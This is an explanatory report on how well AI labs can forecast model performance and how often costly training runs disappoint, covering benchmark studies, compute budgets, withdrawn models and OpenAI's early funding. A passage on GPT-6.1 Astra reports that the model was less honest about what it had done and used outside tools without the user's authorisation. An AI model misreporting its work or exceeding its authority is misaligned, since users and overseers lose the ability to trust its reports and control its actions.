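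This is a large improvement, but the researchers made these forecasts about models that already existed. The largest Delphi model also used only about a sixth as much compute as Chinchilla. Hints of this kind require a correct solution or a stronger model, but a frontier lab may have no stronger model, and nobody has a worked solution to an open research problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect the idea to extend to long agent tasks, which would matter a good deal to labs that sell agents.

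| Study | What the forecast or comparison used | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | Scores of GPT-3 and other models by size | Addition, MMLU and programming | Sudden jumps, such as 8% to 80% |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Compute, for five families of models | 12 multiple-choice benchmarks | The link with compute weakened at almost every step from loss to score |
| Lourie and colleagues | Loss | 46 tasks | 18 improved predictably |
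| Hu and colleagues | The actual loss, or the first 20% of a run | 66 tasks | Average error of 3.56 points from loss and 1.99 with their method |
| Ruan and colleagues | Scores on easier tests | Agent tasks and supposedly sudden abilities | Close, including for later models |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | Smaller models given hints | Two maths tests and one of expert knowledge | Median error of 4.3 points |

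The findings of these studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Ruan and colleagues succeeded by predicting one kind of score from another, and van Adrichem's team succeeded by making the test easier for small models. Neither showed that loss alone is enough to predict scores. A lab can now forecast scores on familiar kinds of test much better than it could in 2022, but it has to do extra work for each one, and customers may want something that no test measures.

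### Progress across the whole field

Averaging over many tests gives a steadier measure than a single test, and so does taking the best result from any lab instead of following one lab. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and follows the highest score that any model has reached.

That score rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). This is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for the period since September 2024.

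Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so the earlier rate was about 8 points a year. A forecast that extended the earlier trend from April 2024 would have been roughly 15 points too low by September 2026, which is nearly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. For a lab that has to sign contracts several years ahead, a change like this matters more than small deviations from the trend.

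Experts have not predicted AI progress especially well either. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with good forecasting records, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert in its survey was substantially underestimating progress. Faster progress than expected is not necessarily good news for a lab, because a lab that underestimates progress also underestimates its rivals.

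### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy at the time of the 2017 grant, has argued for years that AI performance will grow fairly continuously and predictably. In 2021 he debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects powerful AI to arrive suddenly. They were arguing mainly about whether the world would get any warning before AI transformed it, but part of the argument applies to labs and their investors.

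Christiano reasoned that if something is obviously valuable, many people will work on it in many ways, and that most progress is gradual in fields with a lot of spending. He thought a new idea usually starts out worse than the existing technology and attracts attention and money well before overtaking it, so people can see it coming. He thought AI was reasonably likely to look fairly different within 20 years, but less likely to within five.

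He was not certain of any of this. His test of gradual change was whether world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate, he gave about a one in three chance to a fast takeoff, in which AI changes the world too suddenly for the four-year doubling to come first.

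Yudkowsky answered that progress may look gradual in hindsight to someone who knows what to measure, but not at the time or by the measures people care about. The summary illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a minor journal, but its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. The rate of improvement is the same in both years, just as the models in the 20-step example kept halving their mistakes.

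Yudkowsky also doubted that the underlying progress had to be smooth. One of his examples was AlphaGo, which he said contained little new technology but broke the trend for Go programs. Christiano pointed to chess programs, which had improved gradually. Yudkowsky also argued that a slightly weaker AI might not produce the exciting result that persuades a company's board to spend $100 million on a larger version. If so, a small improvement in a lab's technology could lead to a large jump in its funding.

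The index's steady rise over the past two years supports Christiano's view of average performance. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, because a jump in one important ability would be hardest to see in an average. The faster growth after April 2024 also fits an objection someone else made to Christiano, that a new idea may change the speed of progress without causing a visible jump. People would then find each year much like the last and still be badly wrong about where the trend would be in five years.

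### A steady field and an unlucky lab

Even if Christiano is right about the field, an individual lab can't count on success. Suppose 20 labs each have a 10% chance of making an important advance in a given year, and their chances are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. On average two labs succeed, but each lab has a 90% chance of making no important advance that year.

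Over five years, the field has about a 52% chance of producing an advance every year. A particular lab has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing that, and a 59% chance of making no advance.

The field's progress is less certain if the labs tend to have good and bad years together. Suppose half the years are good, and every lab has a 20% chance of success in a good year and none in a bad one. Each lab's average chance is still 10%, but the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year falls from 88% to about 49%. A long record of steady progress suggests either that the labs' successes are not closely correlated, or that much of their progress comes from spending more on methods that already work.

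The second possibility is less worrying for a lab, since it can also spend more on those methods. A lab that misses an advance may also be able to copy it, since ideas leak. If Christiano is right that money flows quickly to promising ideas, such gaps probably close fairly fast. But Yudkowsky observed that no earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon. If customers and investors mostly choose the leader, a lab that catches up a year late may have missed most of the reward.

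Rivals' progress can also make an accurate forecast less useful. Suppose a lab had decided in August 2025 to build a model as good as GPT-5 and had correctly forecast that it would score 150. If the model was ready in September 2026, it would have been 17 points behind the best. The lab could have used the field's trend to estimate fairly well what score to aim for, but not whether its own methods could reach that score.

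## How often expensive training efforts disappoint

A lab usually finds out that its methods can't reach its target score after it has spent the money. If this happens often, training a large model is something of a gamble, however well the lab can forecast the model's loss. Labs rarely announce their failures, but outsiders know a little more about how labs divide their budgets.

### Where the research money goes

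Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI spent its compute budget in 2024, using figures that OpenAI had shown to investors and journalists later saw. The figures were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models for customers, and $1 billion for research compute, a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years in its accounts. Epoch assumed two years, which meant that OpenAI had spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it divided spending between training and research, so Epoch combined them into a total of $5 billion.

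Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs that directly produced the models OpenAI released from spring 2024 to spring 2025. For most models, it estimated the number of arithmetic operations and converted that into dollars at normal rental prices. It had better evidence about the hardware used for GPT-4.5, the most expensive model, so it based that estimate on a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 an hour, which give a cost of roughly $390 million. The cost would be only $130 million at the low end of every range and nearly $1.2 billion at the high end.

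All the final runs together came to about $500 million, a tenth of the $5 billion. The share changes little under other assumptions about OpenAI's accounts. It falls to about 8% if OpenAI was spreading the cost of its research compute over three years, and rises to about 12% if it wasn't spreading the cost at all.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives similar estimates for two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both had to disclose their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

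| Lab | Period | Compute spending on research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because one video model, Hailuo 02, may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, which is somewhat too low because Denain and Wu couldn't also remove the research that went into those models.

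The shares also measure money, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because researchers wait between runs and fix bugs. If final runs get twice as many operations per dollar, a lab that spends 10% of its money on them does about 18% of its calculation there.

The OpenAI figure may also be out of date. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly seven times its total for 2024.

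### What the experiments are for

Between 77% and 90% of these labs' research compute went to something other than the final runs of released models. Some of it went to models that were never released, but the labs also used it to run small experiments, generate training data and test ideas, so not all of it was wasted.

Both the lottery view and the scaling-law view can explain such a budget, so we can't tell from it which is right. Suppose a lab spends $900 million on experiments and then $100 million on a final run. It may have made 900 attempts at a better method, at $1 million each, and nearly all of them failed. Or it may have trained a series of increasingly large test models, each of which performed as forecast, so that it could safely pay for the final run.

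However, a rough calculation suggests that protecting the final run can't explain a budget like this on its own. If an untested run costs $100 million and works with probability p, a lab that keeps trying until one works will spend $100 million/p on average. If the lab first spends $900 million on tests that raise the chance of success to 95%, it will spend about $1,005 million on average. The tests therefore save money only if fewer than about one in ten untested runs would work, which is hard to believe when a lab is scaling up a recipe it already knows.

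This leaves out the months lost when a run fails, and a lab can use the same tests to prepare several runs. Even so, OpenAI probably spent most of the other $4.5 billion on improving its models, though not necessarily on projects that were unlikely to succeed.

Another way to compare the two explanations is to look at the budgets of labs behind the leaders. Because ideas leak, these labs can skip much of the search for rare wins, but they still have to test their own code and data before a large run. If most experiments are part of a search, these labs should spend a much larger share of their money on final runs than OpenAI did.

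MiniMax seems to fit this. Anthropic has said MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, which would be a cheap way to learn from a rival. But Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and so was MiniMax's excluding its video models. Denain and Wu considered the evidence inconclusive, which is fair given three labs and such wide margins of error.

### Runs that break down

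The best public record of technical trouble is the logbook of OPT-175B, a language model that Meta trained in late 2021 as an open counterpart to GPT-3. Engineers wrote down what went wrong day by day, and the published log runs to more than 100 pages. The run used 992 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Over two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart it by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 machines. The loss also shot up several times, and the engineers then resumed from an earlier saved version with a lower learning rate (a setting that controls how far each step changes the network).

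Interruptions roughly doubled the length of the run, which would otherwise have taken about a month. But renting that many chips for two months would have cost only a few million dollars, and Meta's finished model performed about as well as GPT-3.

By 2024, Meta was using far more chips and coping with failures much better. Its report on Llama 3 covers 54 days of training the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 H100 chips. The run stopped 466 times in that period, 419 of them unexpectedly. The team traced most of the unexpected stops to faulty hardware.

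That is an unexpected stop about every three hours. At this rate, a single chip would cause a stop less than once every five years, but a run on 16,384 chips depends on all of them working at once. Meta's engineers had automated most of the recovery and had to intervene substantially only three times. The run still spent more than 90% of its time making progress, so each interruption took up less than about 17 minutes on average. Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours of training for this model, which would cost about $62 million at $2 per chip-hour. Losing a tenth of that time would have cost about $6 million.

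A lab can budget for failures like these, because each is small and there are so many that the total is fairly predictable. The unstable loss in the OPT run was more dangerous because it could have come back after every restart.

### Models that finished but disappointed

Meta had a more serious disappointment in 2025 with Behemoth, the largest model in its Llama 4 family, which it never released. When Meta announced the family in April, it said that Behemoth was still in training. The model has nearly two trillion parameters and uses 288 billion of them for each token. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release to the autumn or later because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. In July the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth, had held it back because of poor results in internal tests, and was considering abandoning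 it.

Meta didn't publish the cost of training Behemoth, but its announcement allows a rough estimate. Meta reported more than 30 trillion tokens of training data and a speed of 390 trillion operations per second per chip. If Behemoth was trained on 30 trillion tokens, that took about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 37 million chip-hours, which would cost about $74 million at $2 an hour. Some of this money was well spent, because Meta had used Behemoth to help train Maverick, a smaller Llama 4 model that it did release.

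Behemoth's failure may have cost Meta much more than the training run itself. In June 2025, Meta put $14.3 billion into the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive to lead a new AI lab. Behemoth can't have been the only reason, but Llama 4's poor reception clearly added to the pressure. A lab that budgets only for a repeat run may therefore badly underestimate the cost of failure.

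GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, disappointed in a different way. It improved as scaling laws had predicted, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but OpenAI charged developers $75 per million tokens the model read, 30 times the price of its standard model, GPT-4o. In April, OpenAI told developers that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service in July because the newer GPT-4.1 did about as well or better on many tasks for much less money. It promised to carry over the qualities users had liked, such as the model's writing.

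According to Epoch's figures, about four-fifths of OpenAI's spending on final runs in that period went to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI soon stopped selling to developers. So even the part of the budget that looks successful went mostly to a model that was soon withdrawn from that market.

Epoch AI found that OpenAI then used less compute to train GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5, although it had previously increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. By then, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning could improve a model more cheaply than further pre-training.

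OpenAI may have had a larger failure before this. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had done at least two large runs for the project that produced GPT-4.5, and that each had fallen short of the researchers' hopes. If that is right, part of the $4.5 billion spent outside the final runs may have paid for a full-sized attempt that OpenAI couldn't use. OpenAI has not published a list of its runs, so outsiders can't check this.

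### Two models withdrawn in 2026

Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised to release it in June, but missed that deadline. Business Today's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations* cited a Bloomberg report that the model was weak at writing and correcting code. In late June Google added more programming examples to the training data, but the model improved less than expected, so Google restarted its training. It is unclear whether Google started from scratch or repeated only the later stages, which would have been much cheaper.

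Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) cited half a dozen current and former Google DeepMind employees who said low morale was contributing to the delays. But the delays may also have lowered morale.

Google's smaller models did not have the same problem. Shao (2026) reported in Fortune that the company released four models in its cheaper Flash line in 106 days while the larger model was still unreleased. Google's ability to train models therefore probably had not broken down in general.

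On 30 September Google announced a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, and a spokesperson said Google no longer planned to release 3.5 Pro, according to The Business Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*. Google hasn't explained why. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* concluded that the company had chosen to concentrate on Gemini 4, which is plausible, since a model due in June would have looked old by October. Google hasn't said what 3.5 Pro cost or how much of the work on it went into Argon. Argon matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index of benchmarks, so Google had caught up on that measure within about three months of missing its June release date for 3.5 Pro.

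The delay seems to have surprised investors. Alphabet's shares fell about 4% on 16 July, after Bloomberg's report. Alphabet was worth trillions of dollars, so even if the report caused only part of the fall, shareholders probably lost far more than the run cost.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra failed in another way. OpenAI said it was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks, but internal tests found that it was less honest about what it had done and more likely to go beyond what the user had authorised. In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release planned for October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that this kind of work involved a trade-off (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

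Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* clarifies the trade-off. OpenAI had reduced "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is complete, but the new model sometimes kept going by using outside tools or services without asking, even when that could be unsafe. A lab could therefore correctly forecast how many tasks a model will complete and still be unable to sell it.

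After cancelling GPT-6.1, OpenAI probably kept the expensive pre-trained model and repeated some of the later training. It had said it would keep refining the underlying model for later versions. It released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, about seven weeks after the cancellation, according to Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems for part of that time, and Epoch estimates that the GPT-4.5 run took at least three months, so there was probably too little time for a new pre-training run unless OpenAI had started work on GPT-6.2 earlier.

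| Model | What went wrong | Estimated cost of training | Delay | What the lab kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | Broken hardware and unstable loss | A few million dollars | About a month | The finished model |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | An unexpected stop every three hours | $62 million | Less than a tenth of the running time | The finished model |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Poor results in internal tests | $74 million | Never released | Its help in training Maverick |
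| GPT-4.5 | Too expensive for what it added | $390 million | None known, but withdrawn from developers within five months | Lessons about what users liked |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | Weak at coding, by press accounts | Unknown | Three months, then cancelled | Unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Less honest and more likely to exceed its authority | Unknown | About seven weeks until GPT-6.2 | Probably the underlying model |

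In the urn model, a losing draw leaves the lab with nothing. At least five of these six efforts produced something useful, so counting failed projects would overstate how much money the labs lost. But the four models that labs withdrew or never released all come from 2025 and 2026, when labs already knew much about scaling laws. Better forecasts of training loss did not prevent weak coding, high prices or bad behaviour in those models.

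All six cases also come from companies that could afford to try again, unlike a young lab with a few months of funding left. Google, for example, had enough money to drop a flagship model and announce another.

### The warning in Anthropic's prospectus

Before its stock-market listing in late 2026, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", as Financial Express reported. The company added that a run may take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars.

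This warning is poor evidence that runs often fail. American rules require a company to tell investors about significant risks before it sells them shares. If it leaves out a risk that later comes about, shareholders may sue. A warning about something that never happens does the company very little harm, so lawyers include almost everything they can think of.

Anthropic's first public filing had 335 pages, 93 of them about risks, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). SpaceX, the rocket company that now also develops AI, had 38 pages on risks. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Zvi, who read the filing closely for his newsletter, thought such documents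 were mostly repetitive boilerplate, though he found some parts important.

Suppose an investor thinks Anthropic's runs are equally likely to have a failure rate of 1% or 30%. Anthropic's lawyers would certainly include the warning if the rate were 30%, and would have a 98% chance of including it if the rate were 1%. Reading the warning should therefore raise the investor's estimate of the probability that the rate is 30% from 50% to about 50.5%.

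The prospectus would be much stronger evidence if it gave the number of failed runs. Anthropic's sentence also does not define "succeed", so a failure could mean that the run crashed, that the model wrote poor code, or that customers did not want the model.

### What it would take to know the failure rate

The six cases can't show how often training efforts fail, because they became public for reasons that have little to do with how common such cases are. Meta chose to publish its engineering records. Google had announced Gemini 3.5 Pro before it was ready, so the delay was public. When a lab quietly stops a run it never announced, there is no such public evidence.

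Even a missed release date is hard to interpret. In June 2024 Anthropic said it would release Claude 3.5 Opus later that year, but it never did. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had trained the model successfully and used it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that Sonnet's training had not involved a larger model. Outsiders still can't say whether Opus performed worse than Anthropic had hoped, cost too much to run, or was never finished.

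Selective publication can badly distort a record, as it did for antidepressants. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the published trials of 12 antidepressants with the full set that companies had registered with the American drug regulator. Of the published trials, 94% appeared positive, but the regulator had judged only 51% of the full set positive. The researchers could measure this gap because companies had to register the trials whatever the result. AI labs have no similar public register of training runs.

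A lab that wanted to give a meaningful failure rate would have to disclose at least:

- every run above a set cost, such as $10 million, recorded before it starts, along with its budget and the results the lab expects;
- the outcome of each run, including those it stopped early or restarted from scratch;
- what it had spent on each run by the time it finished or gave up;
- what a later model reused, such as the network itself, the data or the method.

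The expected results matter because without them a lab could decide afterwards that a disappointing run had only been an experiment. With the costs, outsiders could also work out the share of money spent on runs that failed, which is more useful to an investor than the share of runs that failed. If a lab does 99 successful runs at $10 million each and one failed run at $1 billion, its failure rate is 1%, but it has lost about half of the money it spent.

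Labs have good reason to keep such a list private, since it would show rivals which ideas to avoid. An auditor could keep those ideas secret by checking the full list and publishing only the totals.

Even one lab's complete records would leave its failure rate very uncertain, because labs do few runs at the largest scale. If a lab has done five and all of them worked, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. After 20 runs with no failures, the upper limit would still be about 14%. Several labs could pool their records to narrow this range, but their methods and managers differ, so the average might be a poor guide to any one of them.

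## What OpenAI's first years show

Outsiders know more about OpenAI's early plans and finances than about any other frontier lab's because its founders went to court. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015 and now runs a competitor, sued it and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over its change from a charity into a business. Both sides released old emails and private notes, and a trial in spring 2026 added sworn testimony.

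Each side chose documents that helped its case, and the witnesses testified knowing what had happened since. In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, without ruling on the merits of his complaint, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The best evidence is therefore what people wrote to each other, or to themselves, before they knew the result.

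### The pledge and the money that arrived

Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, first planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce a $1 billion commitment to avoid "sounding hopeless", and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't provide. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) includes his email and reports that the charity had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. Musk conceded at the trial that he had talked of committing up to a billion, according to AI Chief's *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars*.

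The yearly figures come from tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*.

| Year | Donations received | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million (charity only) |
| 2020 | $2.7 million | $13.0 million (charity only) |

Donations over the five years totaled $133 million, about an eighth of the pledge. Spending appears to drop sharply in 2019 because OpenAI moved most of its work into a new for-profit company, whose costs are not in these filings.

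Donations in 2018 also look higher than they were. According to OpenAI's *Schedule O*, a note to its tax return, an unnamed donor promised $20 million in 2017 but paid it in 2018. Accountants count a gift when the donor promises it, and on that basis donations fell from about $53 million in 2017 to $30 million in 2018.

OpenAI began 2018 with $6.5 million in cash, according to that year's filing, set out in Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*. That would have covered less than three months of spending at the 2017 rate, or about six weeks at the 2018 rate.

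OpenAI also had help that doesn't appear as a donation. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that his company had sold OpenAI computing at a discount in the hope of a marketing benefit. A September 2016 email that came out in the lawsuit describes an offer of $60 million of computing for $10 million. If OpenAI had used it all, the $50 million discount would have exceeded the whole Open Philanthropy grant. But OpenAI had left for Google's cloud by early 2018, so it may have used only part.

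### What the founders thought they needed

In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, thought ideas were the main shortage. He told Elon Musk that powerful ideas come from top people and that large computer clusters matter less. He was confident of a "conventionally significant result" within nine months, simply because the staff were so good, but he thought a result that changed the field would be riskier and take longer. OpenAI (2024) published this exchange in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

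By June 2017 he considered computers much more important than he had before. He wrote that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that running many experiments at once was much less useful. Engineers had recently learned to use hundreds of GPUs together on one experiment, so he thought a lab now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete.

If he was right, OpenAI's research was closer to the case in which a draw is too big to split, and a lab just short of the price gets nothing, than to an urn with cheap draws. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, while Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, had about 100,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, and expected them to cost at most $12 million to buy and another $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have covered more than half of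 the first year's total.

He also guessed that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as a person across most kinds of work) would need less than $10 billion of hardware. He wrote that history suggested researchers would find the right algorithms if they had enough computing power. He had no fitted curve to support this, since Kaplan's scaling laws came out two and a half years later.

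However, there is good evidence that money was not what held OpenAI back in 2017. In private notes from November of that year, Brockman estimated that OpenAI could need at most $150 million for 2018, and added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". OpenAI published the notes in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) after Musk's lawyers had quoted parts of them. Sutskever had also complained in July 2017 that there were too few smart people to try out ideas. But Brockman was considering what extra money would do, not what would happen if the lab had $10 million less when it had so little in the bank.

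Money mattered more to OpenAI as it turned to larger experiments. Staff pay made up 59% of its spending in 2016 but only 26% in 2018. Subtracting pay, rent, legal fees and the other itemised costs from the 2018 total leaves about $31 million, most of which probably went on computing. In the end, OpenAI spent about a third of Brockman's upper limit.

### The donor who stopped paying

On 11 August 2017 OpenAI's program beat some of the world's best players at a one-on-one version of Dota 2, a competitive video game. Musk wrote that night that the win was "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. The founders began negotiating over a for-profit company, and by OpenAI's account Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive.

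The talks broke down on 20 September, and Musk said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, paid for salaries and operations in the meantime. OpenAI had lost its largest donor in a quarrel about control, less than six weeks after its most impressive result. Neither a lottery model of research nor a scaling law would have predicted this.

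According to Brockman's notes, Musk complained that he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash and that other people named on the website hadn't contributed. Donations for 2016 and 2017 came to $47 million. If Musk's figure was right and Open Philanthropy had paid its first $10 million, the two had supplied roughly nine-tenths of the total. The presence of other significant funders had reassured Open Philanthropy, but most of their money came from Musk, who stopped paying six months later.

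Musk left the board in February 2018, after telling the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". That December he put its chance of staying relevant at zero and said that it needed billions of dollars every year, and that even raising several hundred million wouldn't be enough. GPT-2 came out seven weeks later, and Microsoft invested $1 billion five months after that. Musk was badly wrong about OpenAI's chances but roughly right about how much money it would need. He was not a neutral forecaster, since he had also tried to merge OpenAI into his car company, Tesla.

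Nine days before Musk's message, Altman had assured him that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. The charity ended 2018 with $18.9 million in cash, enough for a little over four months at that year's rate of spending. Altman was presumably counting money that donors and investors had promised but not yet paid.

### Seven research projects

OpenAI worked on many projects at once in these years. The table compares the best-known ones. The dollar figures are estimates by people outside OpenAI. Where the hardware is public but the cost is not, the table lists the hardware.

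| Project | Hardware or cost | What OpenAI hoped for | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universe, December 2016 | Unknown | A program that could learn to use any software through the screen, keyboard and mouse | OpenAI dropped it and released a simpler set of old video games in 2018 |
| Sentiment neuron, April 2017 | 4 GPUs for a month | A useful way of representing text | The direct forerunner of GPT |
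| Dota 2, 2017 to 2019 | 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores at once by mid-2018 | Proof that programs could become highly capable by playing against themselves | A win over the world champions in April 2019 |
| Robot hand, 2018 to 2019 | Unknown | A Rubik's cube solved with one hand, or a similar trick | An unreliable solution in October 2019. OpenAI later closed its robotics team |
| GPT, June 2018 | 8 GPUs for a month | One model that could adapt to many language tasks | Records on 9 of 12 tests, and the basis for GPT-2 |
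| GPT-2, February 2019 | Tens of thousands of dollars | Short stories and a good dialogue program | Passable stories, and wide public attention |
| GPT-3, 2020 | About $4.6 million | Better results from the same method at a much larger scale | OpenAI's first widely sold product, and later ChatGPT |

These costs are for individual runs or systems and exclude salaries and failed attempts. Even so, the final Dota system took at least several hundred times as much compute to train as the first GPT.

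The sentiment neuron came from a small project led by Alec Radford. His team trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, and found that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive, even though the training used no sentiment labels. For GPT, Radford and his colleagues replaced the older network with a Transformer and the reviews with thousands of books.

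OpenAI's forecasts for its own projects varied in accuracy. In June 2017 Sutskever expected to solve one-against-one Dota within a month, but it took two. He also promised that within six months the robot hand would solve a Rubik's Cube, spin a pen or rotate a pair of balls. Solving the cube took 28 months, and even then the hand solved only about a fifth of the hardest scrambles. In July he expected to have completely solved adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool a classifier) by the end of August, but researchers are still working on the problem.

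His longer forecasts were less accurate. He wrote that within three years robotics should be completely solved, and AI should prove a long-standing unproven theorem and consistently win programming competitions. None of this had happened by July 2020. He also expected convincing chatbots, and GPT-3 came fairly close.

Sutskever did best on Dota, where he could watch the program improve with each day of training. That fits Nelson's point that improvements are easier to predict than advances. The program's improvement with more training is also a small-scale example of the case for scaling.

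### Whether anyone could have picked out GPT in 2017

Sutskever's update to Musk on 12 June 2017 covered compute, Dota, learning new games, the robot hand and self-play, in which programs improve by competing with one another. He mentioned language only because some of the programs were inventing their own. He didn't name the sentiment neuron, which his team had announced two months earlier, though he may have included it among "a few more cool smaller projects". The same day, researchers at Google posted the paper that introduced the Transformer. A donor who chose OpenAI's projects in March 2017 could not have chosen GPT, because the Transformer, its main component, was not yet public.

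For some time after that, OpenAI's leaders still didn't expect language to matter most. In November 2017 Brockman hoped OpenAI would be in a "totally diff world" after the robot hand and full five-against-five Dota. The following January he told Musk that self-play was the credible path to AGI. By December 2018, six months after GPT, Altman was reporting fast progress on language, but he described the plans for Dota and the hand first.

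The clearest evidence is OpenAI's tax return for 2018, which listed the robot hand and a win over strong amateur Dota players as the year's technical achievements and left out GPT. OpenAI signed the return in November 2019, nine months after GPT-2 had made headlines.

All this supports the commenter who thought this kind of research was unpredictable, but GPT's success was not just luck. Radford picked the right project, and he and Sutskever, a co-author on both the sentiment neuron and GPT papers, had reasons to think that a network would learn something useful from predicting text. But they did not persuade the lab to make GPT its main project.

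In 2017, a funder who wanted to pay only for the most promising project would probably have chosen Dota. Open Philanthropy instead gave general support to the whole lab, which allowed for a cheap experiment that nobody outside the lab had asked for.

Training GPT took eight GPUs for a month, which would have cost several thousand dollars to rent. OpenAI could have afforded that on almost any budget that kept it open, so the grant can't have determined whether it could pay for GPT. At most, the grant helped determine whether OpenAI could still employ Radford and had spare computers for him in 2018, and whether it was strong enough a year later to raise money for something much bigger.

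The Dota project was useful to OpenAI too. Its engineers learned from it how to run very large training jobs, and the company later used the same reinforcement-learning method to train its chat models on people's ratings. The win in August 2017 also brought attention. Nadella congratulated the founders, and Musk promised in reply to make sure people knew about Microsoft's help, The American Bazaar reported.

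### What persuaded Microsoft

Despite the congratulations, Microsoft decided around the start of 2018 not to do more for OpenAI. Nadella wrote to colleagues that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft get ahead. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, worried mainly that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" (TechCentral.ie quoted both emails). Scott was still doubtful in March 2018, and has testified that he feared the talks with OpenAI would be a big distraction, according to GeekWire.

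He became more interested at a dinner with Altman later that year. He learned that Altman was going to run OpenAI full time and raise $500 million, and that Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board, was investing. OpenAI had also designed a "capped-profit" company, in which investors could earn at most a fixed multiple of what they put in. The multiple was 100 for the first investors, so the cap would limit their returns only if the company was enormously successful.

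In June 2019 Scott and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, asked the board to approve $1 billion. They warned that Google had pulled ahead by training models on its own infrastructure and that Microsoft was scrambling to replicate the results. Without OpenAI, Scott wrote, Microsoft's gaps in experience and talent would make its own programme slow and risky. He also wanted a customer whose enormous training runs would show Microsoft what its cloud service, Azure, needed to become.

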